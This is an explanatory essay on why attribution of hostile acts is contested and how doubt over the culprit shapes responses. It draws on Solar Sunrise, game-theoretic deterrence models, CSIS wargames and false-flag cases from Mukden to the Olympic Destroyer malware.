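# Contested attribution of hostile acts and how it divides those who must respond

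## What attribution is and who has to agree on it

Attribution is the judgment of who is responsible for a hostile act, from the tool that did the damage up to the person or government that ordered it. In February 1998, intruders spent three weeks breaking into unclassified American military computers while the United States prepared for possible operations in the Gulf, and Pentagon officials feared Iraq was responsible. After about a week they leaned towards ordinary hackers, but "we didn't know for sure", John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in the DVIDS military news report *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*. The intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in California. They took direction from a teenager in Israel, according to documents at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute.

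The case investigators called Solar Sunrise ended with a clear answer. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise* memo describes a court-ordered wiretap on data traffic, searches of both homes on 25 February, and two confessions made with the parents in the room. In other cases, investigators reach a finding but someone whose help they need rejects it. Attribution is contested when parties whose cooperation matters disagree about who is responsible, or about whether anyone is. These parties, the responders, may be governments, agencies, allies, companies or publics. The harm from a dispute depends on who disputes the finding, for how long, and how the dispute changes the response.

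Who has to agree depends on what the victim wants to do. A company can block an intruder without anyone else's agreement. A prosecutor has to convince a jury, and a government that wants joint sanctions has to convince other governments. NATO decides by consensus, so it cannot act if any member objects.

### From the machine to the party to blame

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, invents a case to show why "who did it?" has more than one answer. An attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is eighty-four. George has taken over her machine from a computer in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, the officer mentioned to his friend over dinner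 that activity at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but they did not talk about hacking.

Investigators can identify the machine used without identifying the perpetrator. Tracing an act to an internet address in Greece under George's name does not prove that George was responsible, since someone may have stolen his login. Similarly, knowing which car hit a pedestrian does not tell the police who was driving. Lin also allows for the perpetrator to be a program running on its own, which is what investigators would face with an AI agent of unknown origin.

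Knowing George's name does not settle who is to blame. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece (the attack started there), China (George's citizenship), the crime group, or Russia (the dinner). More forensic work cannot settle which of them is to blame, because the remaining question is what "responsible" means. There is a convention for armed forces. If a warship fires on another country's ship, the victim holds the flag state responsible and leaves it to that state to show that the captain acted without authority. There is no such presumption for hackers. Lin adapts a scale from the analyst Jason Healey, on which a state may be unable to detect the hacking, forbid it without being able to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or carry it out itself. Governments have not agreed where on that scale blame begins, so two allies could accept every fact about George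 and still disagree about whether Russia is responsible. Governments' views can also change. Before September 2001, a state was responsible for private groups on its soil if it had "effective control" over them; afterwards, the United States held that harbouring terrorists was enough, and the UN Security Council agreed.

The gap between identifying an attacker and establishing who was behind the attack is older than computers. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Police caught the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, on the spot, but that did not settle whether he was an agent of the Serbian state. Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia a month later. Rid and Buchanan divide attribution by task. Technical staff establish how an attack worked, operational analysts establish what kind of operation it was, and senior officials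 judge who was behind it and why. In their account, uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the senior one. Investigators can use files and logs to establish how an intruder got in, but they need hypotheses to explain the motive, and a lot of technical detail does not make those hypotheses any firmer.

### What investigators know and what they can show

Forensic traces are the easiest evidence to publish. They include internet addresses, reused code, the hours at which an operator works and the language settings of a keyboard. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant used them to describe a group it called APT1, whose traffic came largely from Shanghai and whose operators mostly used keyboards set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant then matched the group's mission, resources and location to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and claimed high confidence in the match. It also conceded, as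 Lin recounts, that some other secret and well-funded organisation might have run the same campaign from just outside the unit's gates, a possibility the traces could not rule out. Working hours and language settings are also easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan point out, though investigators rely on both.

Intercepted communications and human sources can supply the missing step. A spy in a leader's office may report that the leader gave the order, and Lin thinks such a report could be conclusive when it fits the forensics. Governments can rarely release this material, because doing so would expose the spy or show the adversary which channel to close. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it reportedly relied in part on monitoring tools it had already planted. According to Rid and Buchanan, investigators tied Moonlight Maze, an early espionage campaign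 that came to light in 1998, to the Russian government only after supplementing the digital traces with signals intelligence, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings.

Evidence about past behaviour and motive is partly public. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a later spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared code that was not in general circulation. Motive is weaker evidence, and anyone who follows the news can argue from it, as they could in February 1998, when Iraq had a motive.

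So governments tend to be least willing to release the evidence that best shows who gave the order. One exception came in 2014, when a researcher at the firm CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online handle to a photo album, and the photographs to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. But Rid and Buchanan observe that the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators who made a mistake or gave no thought to forensics. A public case is therefore likely to be strongest against careless attackers, who may not be the most important ones.

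### Confidence and standards of proof

Intelligence agencies are rarely certain, so they grade how uncertain their judgments are. In the United States the rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It first set them in 2007 and last reapproved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive itself, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence and bars them from putting a level of each in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that something happened or will happen. Each phrase for it has a fixed range, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely", 80 to 95 for "very likely" and 95 to 99 for "almost certain". Confidence concerns the quantity and quality of the sources behind a judgment and the soundness of its reasoning.

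An agency could thus think it likely that a state ordered an attack and hold that view with low confidence, if the whole case hung on one doubtful informant. The directive fixes percentages for likelihood but has no definitions of high, moderate and low confidence. Lin quotes the wording in use:

- High confidence generally means high-quality information, or a question that permits a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
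- Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough quality or corroboration to go higher.
- Low confidence means questionable or fragmentary information, or serious concerns about the sources.

Two agencies can report "moderate" and "low" confidence on the same case while agreeing about what probably happened, and the public will think they disagree. ODNI also tells analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and to point out significant differences between agencies to their readers, so some of the disagreement that reaches decision-makers is intended.

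How much proof an attribution needs depends on what it will be used for. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, presented to an impartial judge or jury, and may exclude evidence that the police gathered improperly. National security officials are not bound by these rules. They use whatever evidence they have, however they obtained it, openly favor their own country's interests, and often have to act on moderate or low confidence. Lin describes their standard as whether a decision is reasonable given everything known.

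The legal scholar Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Lin cites, finds that international law sets no specific standard of evidence for using force in self-defence. He suggests that charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence, which he places above the balance of evidence and below the criminal standard. He also warns states against resorting to self-defence on casual evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a victim state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the proof lies in territory that the other state controls. The facts must still lead logically to a single conclusion.

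Much public argument comes from people applying one of these standards to a decision made under another. After the Sony attack, critics called the published evidence against North Korea weak and thought a disgruntled insider was more likely to be responsible. One security expert wanted evidence good enough for a court of law. Lin finds this ironic, given how much latitude international judges have allowed. It is only partly ironic, though, because the critics had another explanation, and the Corfu Channel rule gives most weight to facts that permit only one conclusion.

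### The chain from incident to response

Between an incident and a joint response, investigators gather evidence, analysts interpret it, a government or company makes a public claim, the public and allies believe the claim or don't, and the responders decide together how to act. A dispute can start at any of these steps.

The attacker has the first chance to start a dispute over attribution, by tampering with the evidence. In a false flag operation, the attacker makes the evidence point to someone else, as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware did at the 2018 Winter Olympics. A state that controls the site can keep investigators out. Some evidence also disappears with time, because an internet provider may soon delete the records that link an IP address to a customer.

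Analysts with the same evidence can interpret it differently. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which knocked out 30,000 workstations, and then assuming out of prejudice that Iran had directed them. Accused governments can also misread evidence. Lin, drawing on talks with experts from a major cyber power, suggests that some official denials are half sincere. In this account, leaders ask their technicians about an accusation, and the technicians look at one incident in isolation and correctly answer that the evidence from it is never definitive. The leaders, who wanted that answer, then repeat it publicly. Lin does not claim that this explains most denials.

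People disagree about how much evidence to reveal in a public attribution, the open statement naming a culprit. In October 2012 the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Aramco attack in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, although he had offered no evidence of a link. In May 2014 the Justice Department revealed much more when it indicted five Chinese officers, naming victims and giving the timing of thefts, but it kept back most of the forensic detail. Rid and Buchanan favour openness. They argue that detail makes an attribution more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis and helps other potential victims defend themselves. Governments can also protect secret sources by leaving the accusation to a private firm. But Lin notes that such firms profit from publicity and face no independent review, and that foreign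 governments may assume they speak for Washington. Some victims who know who attacked them choose not to name anyone.

People then have to believe the attribution. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American envoy offered to show the French president, Charles de Gaulle, photographs of the Soviet missiles. De Gaulle declined to look because the American president's word was enough for him. Lin doubts that any ally would do the same now, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and the failed claims about Iraqi weapons. An attacker can exploit this distrust without deceiving any intelligence service. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, a false flag may serve mainly to weaken public confidence in attribution and therefore the political will to respond.

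Responders who agree on who is guilty may still disagree about whether to act. Each has a response threshold, the probability of guilt above which it is willing to act, and Lin expects that threshold to vary with the proposed action and the suspect. A government might expel diplomats on evidence that it would not accept as grounds for an airstrike. Formal rules make a joint decision harder still, because any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution authorising force, whatever the other members think of the evidence.

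### Delay, division and the wrong target

A doubtful attribution can delay, divide or prevent a response, or lead to a forceful response against the wrong party. People tend to discuss these as a single failure, but the remedy for one can cause another.

Accurate attribution often takes time. Lin considers early judgments generally less believable than later ones because investigators know less when they make them. But political events may move faster than the investigation, and Rid and Buchanan think this limits even the best-resourced agencies.

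Division is different because more time may not resolve it. Even after investigators have learned all they are going to learn, some allies may act while others refuse, or nobody may act at all. Rid and Buchanan worry that states may stop fearing exposure if it has no real consequences.

Responders who agree too soon on who is to blame can strike the wrong party, and a stubborn dissenter might prevent this. On 18 February 1998, a week before the searches in California, the FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998) message told every field office that the scale of the intrusions, and their timing on the eve of major military operations, had raised major concerns. Had Washington retaliated that week based on timing and motive, it would have hit a country that had no part in the break-ins.

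## How doubt about the culprit changes the response

Striking Iraq in February 1998 would have been a mistake, but so would ignoring a real Iraqi attack. A government that is unsure who attacked it has to decide which of these mistakes it would rather risk. A simple formula describes that choice and helps explain why allies who have seen the same evidence can disagree about what to do.

### The response threshold

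Suppose a responder gains B by punishing the guilty party, loses C by punishing an innocent one, and neither gains nor loses by doing nothing. If the suspect is guilty with probability p, punishment is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive only if

p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the response threshold, the probability of the suspect's guilt above which the responder acts. If a mistaken response does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the harm is three times the good, and to 0.9 if it is nine times.

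B and C depend on the response as well as on the responder. C is small for expelling diplomats, whom a government can let back in with an apology, and large for an airstrike. The suspect matters too, because a nuclear power can hit back even when it is guilty, and the risk of retaliation reduces B. If that risk reduces B to zero, the threshold rises to 1, and no amount of proof will lead to action.

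Inaction may also do harm, if voters are angry or the attacker is likely to try again. If that harm is n, the threshold falls to (C − n)/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 3, a harm of 1 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. Public anger can therefore make a government more willing to punish a suspect even though the suspect is no more likely to be guilty.

### Three allies and a planted clue

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of guilt, p/(1 − p), by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if it is not.

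In a hypothetical case, three allies initially put the probability that the suspect is guilty at 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The bold ally has a threshold of 0.6, the middle ally 0.75 and the cautious ally 0.9. Investigators next produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 56 to 3. Two clues then turn up, one after the other, that the real attacker planted to make the suspect look innocent. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so each divides the odds by four.

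| Stage | Probability of guilt | Allies willing to act | Unanimity rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.70 | Bold | No action | No action |
| After the evidence | 0.95 | All three | Action | Action |
| After one planted clue | 0.82 | Bold and middle | No action | Action |
| After two planted clues | 0.54 | None | No action | No action |

A group that needs unanimity has the threshold of its most cautious member, while a three-member group that decides by majority has the threshold of its middle member. An attacker can stop a unanimous group by cutting the odds that the suspect is guilty from 56:3 to below 9:1, slightly more than halving them, but has to cut them more than sixfold to stop a majority. NATO needs consensus, so it is more exposed to this tactic. However, unanimity also protects the innocent. When the probability of guilt is 0.82, a majority would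 punish the suspect despite a more than one in six chance that it is innocent.

An ally's distrust of the source can have the same effect as a planted clue. A ratio of 8 might describe an intelligence service that would accuse a guilty suspect 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time. An ally that remembers the failed claims about Iraqi weapons may think the service would accuse an innocent suspect 40 per cent of the time. For that ally the ratio is 2, and its estimate rises only to 0.82. Unanimity fails if this is the cautious ally, but nothing changes if it is the middle ally, because 0.82 is above its threshold.

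This calculation overstates the forger's influence because it assumes the allies take each clue at face value. Allies who suspect a forgery should give the clue a ratio closer to 1, which barely changes the odds, and they shouldn't count two clues from the same source as independent. But the forger only has to push one ally below its threshold.

### How one aggressive suspect emboldens the others

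The attackers discussed so far do not react to the defender's doubt about whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models attackers who anticipate this doubt and take it into account when deciding whether to attack.

Their model has one defender and any number of potential attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack. Each attacker knows privately how much it would gain, relative to what retaliation would cost it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the origin of a possible attack, such as the systems hit, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal can mislead in three ways:

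- A false alarm points to an attack when there was none.
- A detection failure looks like business as usual when there was an attack.
- A misidentification points to the wrong attacker.

The defender retaliates when its belief in a suspect's guilt exceeds the threshold C/(B + C). Baliga and colleagues scale the payoffs so that B and C add up to 1. An attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. The model has exactly one equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does.

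The defender's belief about who attacked depends on both the signal and how often it expects each suspect to attack. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that country more, and all the others less, whenever it detects an attack. The others see that they are less likely to suffer retaliation for their own attacks, so they attack more often too. This can happen even if the suspects are not allies and don't know each other's plans.

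Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the American habit of planning deterrence one adversary at a time. If Washington assumes that every attack comes from China or Russia, a smaller power can attack with little risk of punishment, and its attacks make China and Russia less suspect. By the same reasoning, the best countries to impersonate in a false-flag attack are, other things being equal, aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise, because a signal that points to them is especially convincing. Their example is the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. The case fits, but it can't show whether Russia would have attacked less if North Korea had had a better reputation, which is the most important part of the theory.

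### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better information can lead a defender to deter fewer attacks, as in an invented example from Baliga and colleagues. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is about 76 per cent sure that Israel was behind it, and when it looks Saudi, Iran is certain, so it retaliates in both cases. The threat of retaliation deters both countries when they have little to gain from attacking. Israel attacks at four out of five opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half of them.

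Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is no longer good evidence against Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia begins attacking at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel also falls below its threshold for retaliating. In the new equilibrium Iran never retaliates and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

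In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect, so misidentification plays no part. The United States retaliates when it is at least 50 per cent sure that an attack took place. Its analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they find it, the United States is certain to retaliate. When they don't, they take the possibility of a false alarm more seriously, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet. They become less willing to act on evidence that used to be good enough, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. The discovery backfires only if North Korea knows what the analysts can do, so a defender that improves its methods in secret can only gain.

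Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can identify. Missing an attack also helps if the defender would otherwise detect it but be unable to tell who did it. Baliga and colleagues apply this to Solar Sunrise. If confusion with independent hackers made Washington unwilling to answer a genuine Iraqi attack, then Washington would have been better off not noticing the hackers. This is true of deterrence in the model, but a real defender also needs to notice intruders in order to remove them.

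A defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance, for instance through a published doctrine. In another of their examples, commitment raises the chance of retaliation from one half to three quarters after a clear signal and lowers it from one half to zero after an ambiguous one. Once a firm policy deters most attacks, a larger share of the remaining ambiguous signals are false alarms. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) give a general audience the same advice, to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. They use the case of stolen fighter-jet plans, where the evidence seems to point to China but others could easily have planted it.

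Holding back is harder if the government has milder options. When in doubt, a defender will be tempted to use a weaker weapon where it would otherwise have used a stronger one, so attackers have less to fear. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while adding a weaker one may damage it. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some objections to this, including the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

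### Why a victim may tolerate an attack

A victim that knows who attacked it may still do nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a two-player "blame game". The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

What matters in this game is whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. It might be vulnerable because the victim can strike back, or because exposure would embarrass it at a bad moment. The victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses C by blaming an invulnerable one, perhaps because it ends up looking weak. Silence costs it n. If the victim can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, it should blame only if its estimate v that the attacker is vulnerable satisfies

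v > (C − n)/(g + C).

This has the same form as the response threshold that includes the harm of inaction, but it uses the probability that naming the suspect would do any good instead of the probability that the suspect did it. Better forensics may not show whether naming the suspect would help.

A victim that can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable always blames a vulnerable one, but blames an invulnerable one only if staying silent would do the victim more harm than speaking. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why the Syrian government did not at first even acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria. Syria had no good way to retaliate, and accusing Israel without responding would have exposed its weakness. In 2016, silence became the more harmful choice for the United States. President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on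 Russia, but after the theft and leak of Democratic Party documents, the outcry over his government's silence grew, and it named Russia.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since Israel is called invulnerable largely because Syria did nothing. A country may also stay silent because it hasn't noticed the attack. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran did not immediately blame anyone for Stuxnet because it may have thought the attackers were invulnerable. But according to Baliga and colleagues, Iranian officials suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs during the attack, and it was European researchers who found the worm.

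In the blame game model, investing in attribution alone does little to deter attacks. An attacker that is invulnerable to blame always attacks, even if the victim knows who it is, though real states have other reasons for restraint that the model omits. A vulnerable attacker that already expects blame will hold back only if it would gain less from attacking or lose more from being blamed. Better attribution does help when countries' capabilities are very unequal, because a country that can't identify its attackers may decide that it has little to lose by attacking first.

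### What happens when the responders disagree

In both models the responding side is a single player with one belief and one set of payoffs, and it carries out whatever it decides. The models leave out allies who must be persuaded, agencies that read the evidence differently and voters who think the government is lying. The accused can't deny the charge, offer another explanation or accuse the victim of inventing the attack. Edwards and colleagues also set aside cases in which a victim blames someone it knows to be innocent.

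Baliga and colleagues find that a defender more willing to retaliate faces fewer attacks from everyone. Suppose the defender is a coalition of the three allies, and requiring unanimity raises its threshold for retaliating from the middle ally's 0.75 to the cautious ally's 0.9. The finding then implies that every potential attacker will attack at least as often as before, including those that have never planted a clue.

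Majority rule doesn't solve the problem if the value of acting depends on who joins in. After one planted clue, the allies think the suspect is guilty with probability 0.82, and the cautious ally drops out. Suppose the middle ally had B = 1 and C = 3, but its B falls to 0.6 because sanctions are less effective without the cautious ally. Its threshold rises to 0.83, so it drops out too. The bold ally had B = 1 and C = 1.5. If its B falls to 0.3 when it acts alone, its threshold also rises to 0.83, and it drops out as well. Two of the three allies would have acted on the same evidence if the cautious ally had stayed. A coalition can collapse this way without any member changing its mind about who is guilty, though these numbers are invented and an ally that values acting on principle would hold out longer.

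The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model also can't become an attacker. They point out that if every country could both attack and defend, one mistaken retaliation might lead to another and spread the conflict. Retaliation might also stop after the first mistake if the country that was hit couldn't tell who was responsible.

### What players did in three wargames

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has run exercises that allow a rough check on these ideas. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes three games in which experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials after a deadly cyberattack on the United States.

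In the Russia game, an attack blacked out major cities in winter just as Moscow renewed its war in Ukraine, and a few people died as an indirect result. One security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence. Another thought the attackers were activist hackers, possibly from Romania, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view. Some players wanted to accuse Russia publicly and retaliate at once. Others thought they could do little until the attribution was firm, and one asked, "How do we go to our allies with this and justify retaliating with force?" The group discussed lesser measures, such as sending troops to Poland or targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa, and some players wanted room to back down if the culprit proved to be a criminal gang.

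This is roughly what the threshold formula predicts. The players had the same evidence but differed over whether it was enough, and doubt pushed them towards responses in which a mistake would do less harm. They also worried about the consequences of waiting. One feared that if Russia got away with it, China might try the same thing a few years later. Baliga and colleagues also treat deterrence as a problem with many adversaries, but in their account China benefits because Russia's reputation draws suspicion away from it, not because it learns from Russia's success.

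In the China game, hackers poisoned Chicago's drinking water while Beijing was blockading Taiwan. American agencies had only low confidence that the hackers were based in China. One player called a response premature, but the crisis over Taiwan seems to have eased most doubts about who was responsible. In the terms of the worked example, the players' prior was so high that they hardly needed forensic evidence. But unlike in 1998, the obvious suspect was guilty in all three scenarios, so the games could show the harm from hesitation much better than the harm from a false accusation.

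In the Iran game, by contrast, the players learned with high confidence that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands of people, and they called almost at once for military strikes. At the end of each game the organisers asked, "Are we at war?" All but one of the players in the Iran game said yes, as did nine of eleven in the China game and six of ten in the Russia game. Those who said no in the Russia game still questioned the attribution, but also questioned Russia's intent and feared escalation.

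The votes rise with confidence in the attribution, but they also rise with the number of deaths, and Iran was the adversary that players feared least. Harding and colleagues say that three games can't separate these causes. More deaths raise the benefit of punishing the culprit and the harm from doing nothing, while a weaker enemy makes punishment less dangerous, so the formula would predict a harsher response to Iran even if the evidence had been no better than in the Russia game. The researchers would like to run 30 to 40 more games that vary one factor at a time, and they also propose to run the exercise with NATO allies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In the first three games, all the players represented the same government, and the allies whom one player worried about persuading did not take part.

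## Staged attacks and planted clues

In all three CSIS games, the obvious suspect was guilty. A false flag is meant to make an innocent party the obvious suspect. The perpetrator may stage an event, plant clues or claim to be someone else. Investigators eventually exposed all the well-known cases, so nobody can tell from them how often such deceptions succeed.

### The explosion at Mukden

On the night of 18 September 1931, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small charge beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. The Japanese army blamed Chinese saboteurs and began attacking Chinese positions within hours. China appealed to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN.

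The League's Council made decisions by unanimous vote, and Japan was a member. On 30 September the Council noted promises from both sides to keep the incident from spreading. Eight days later the Japanese army bombed the town of Chinchow, and in November it captured Tsitsihar, a provincial capital in the north. On 10 December, with Japan's consent, the Council agreed to send a commission of enquiry, led by the British politician Lord Lytton. Japanese troops took Chinchow on 3 January 1932 and extended the fighting to Harbin in February. On 1 March Manchuria became the nominally independent state of Manchukuo, which, the Library of Congress notes, already existed when the commission arrived in April. The commission published the *Lytton Report* on 2 October, more than a year after the explosion.

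The commission did not name whoever had set off the charge. It found that any damage to the track had not stopped the next southbound train from arriving on time and did not justify military action. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* reported that the commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and the claim that Manchukuo had grown out of a genuine independence movement. A League committee reached the same view in February 1933. According to the United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria*, the committee accepted that Japanese officers might have believed they were defending themselves that night, but held that political aims had inspired the later operations.

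This was a clever way around the dispute, because League members who disagreed about the explosion could still agree that a slightly damaged railway did not justify occupying Manchuria. But the cover story survived even after an Allied tribunal in Tokyo found in 1948 that Japanese officers had planned the incident. An online Library of Congress summary still attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

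Japan rejected even the commission's limited findings. In its official observations, it complained that the commission had disregarded unimpeachable sources, such as Japan's own representatives, and given too much credit to obscure or unknown ones. The League adopted the report in 1933 and refused to recognise Manchukuo. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945.

The staging probably had little effect on this outcome. The other powers were in an economic depression and did not want to fight Japan over Manchuria. In the earlier formula, their response threshold was close to 1 because they had so little to gain from confronting Japan, and even a confession from the lieutenant might not have made them act. The doubt about the explosion still gave them a respectable reason to wait for a report, and the Japanese army used the time to finish the occupation.

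### Gleiwitz and Mainila

The two staged incidents of 1939 did much less to delay foreign governments' responses. On 31 August, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man they had murdered, as proof of a Polish attack. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. According to notes of a meeting on 22 August, Hitler had told his generals that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not matter whether anyone found it plausible. Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September.

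On 26 November, the Soviet government accused Finnish artillery of killing four Soviet soldiers at the border village of Mainila. Finland denied it and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November, and the League expelled it on 14 December. Historians generally think the Soviets staged the incident.

Both stories served mainly as pretexts for the attacker's own soldiers and citizens, who had few other sources of news and no say in the decision. Such a story can serve its purpose even if an investigation would disprove it. Exposing it abroad does little to stop a war that has already started, which is one reason the US government warned of a staged pretext before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

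### The clues in Olympic Destroyer

Attackers plant clues in malware to deceive the specialists who will analyse it. The malware Olympic Destroyer struck on 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It spread by itself between computers, stealing passwords as it went. It knocked out Wi-Fi, display screens and the website where spectators printed their tickets. It also disabled ski lifts and gates at a nearby resort, where the security firm Kaspersky later examined an infected server, as it recounts in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. The organisers restored their systems within twelve hours, according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattack Aimed to Disrupt Opening of Winter Olympics*, and on 11 February they confirmed the cyberattack but did not name a suspect.

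Within days, different private research teams had attributed the program to North Korea, China and Russia, as Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes.

The case against North Korea began with Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroys files. It overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Analysts at Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, had seen that logic in only one other wiper. It belonged to Bluenoroff, an offshoot of the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers blamed for the Sony attack. Olympic Destroyer also checked for a file whose name resembled those in Bluenoroff's malware for robbing banks. Talos considered the file name a weak clue and the wiper a stronger one. But published reports had described both, so anyone could have copied them.

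Kaspersky found other details that did not fit Lazarus. Lazarus's malware and Olympic Destroyer both locked parts of their code with a password. Lazarus used passwords of more than thirty characters and never stored them in the program. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the program had to contain it in order to spread unaided, so the password gave no protection. North Korea also had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the ceremony.

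The evidence against China came from Intezer, an Israeli company that looks for reused code. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group that researchers associate with China. However, the APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Another overlap was harder to dismiss because Olympic Destroyer generated encryption keys with a function that, according to Intezer, only the Chinese group APT10 had ever used. Talos had no innocent explanation for this and acknowledged that it might be a real mistake by the malware's author.

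Other traces in Olympic Destroyer resembled NotPetya, the destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. Both programs stole passwords with code derived from Mimikatz and spread by misusing legitimate Windows administration tools. Olympic Destroyer also contained unused pieces of a published demonstration of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows that NotPetya had used. Talos could not tell whether these pieces were a trap for analysts or the remains of an unfinished feature. Microsoft's security team announced that it had found a related method, EternalRomance, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware*, written after Kaspersky presented its findings in March, still repeats the withdrawn claim as fact.

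The resemblance to NotPetya was the most useful of these clues, because Britain blamed NotPetya on Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in February 2018, the month of the Olympic attack. Kaspersky played the resemblance down because the two programs deleted backups and logs in similar ways but with different code, and security blogs had already discussed the commands they used. The reasoning was sound, but it shows how planted clues can protect an attacker even when nobody believes them, because an analyst who suspects that some clues are forged has to trust all similar clues less, including any that are genuine.

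### The forged header

The best forgery was in a part of the file that few analysts examined. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, in most of the Windows programs they build. It lists which tools produced the program's parts and how many parts each one supplied. Two programs with identical Rich headers probably come from the same authors, or at least from the same set of tools. On 13 February, Kaspersky noticed that the header in the Olympic wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. The company knew of no other file, clean or malicious, with the same header.

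The researchers then checked whether the header matched the program it was in. The header described a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from 1998, which was accurate for the Bluenoroff program. But the Olympic wiper contained startup code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the researchers built nearly the same program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header. The Olympic attackers must have copied theirs from the North Korean malware.

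A second version of the wiper supported this. Someone in France, where one victim had its headquarters, uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. According to its timestamp, the attackers had built it less than two hours after they hit the ski resort. This version shut computers down without the usual sixty-minute wait, and its header appeared to be genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were rushing to cause visible damage before the ceremony and forgot to add the forgery.

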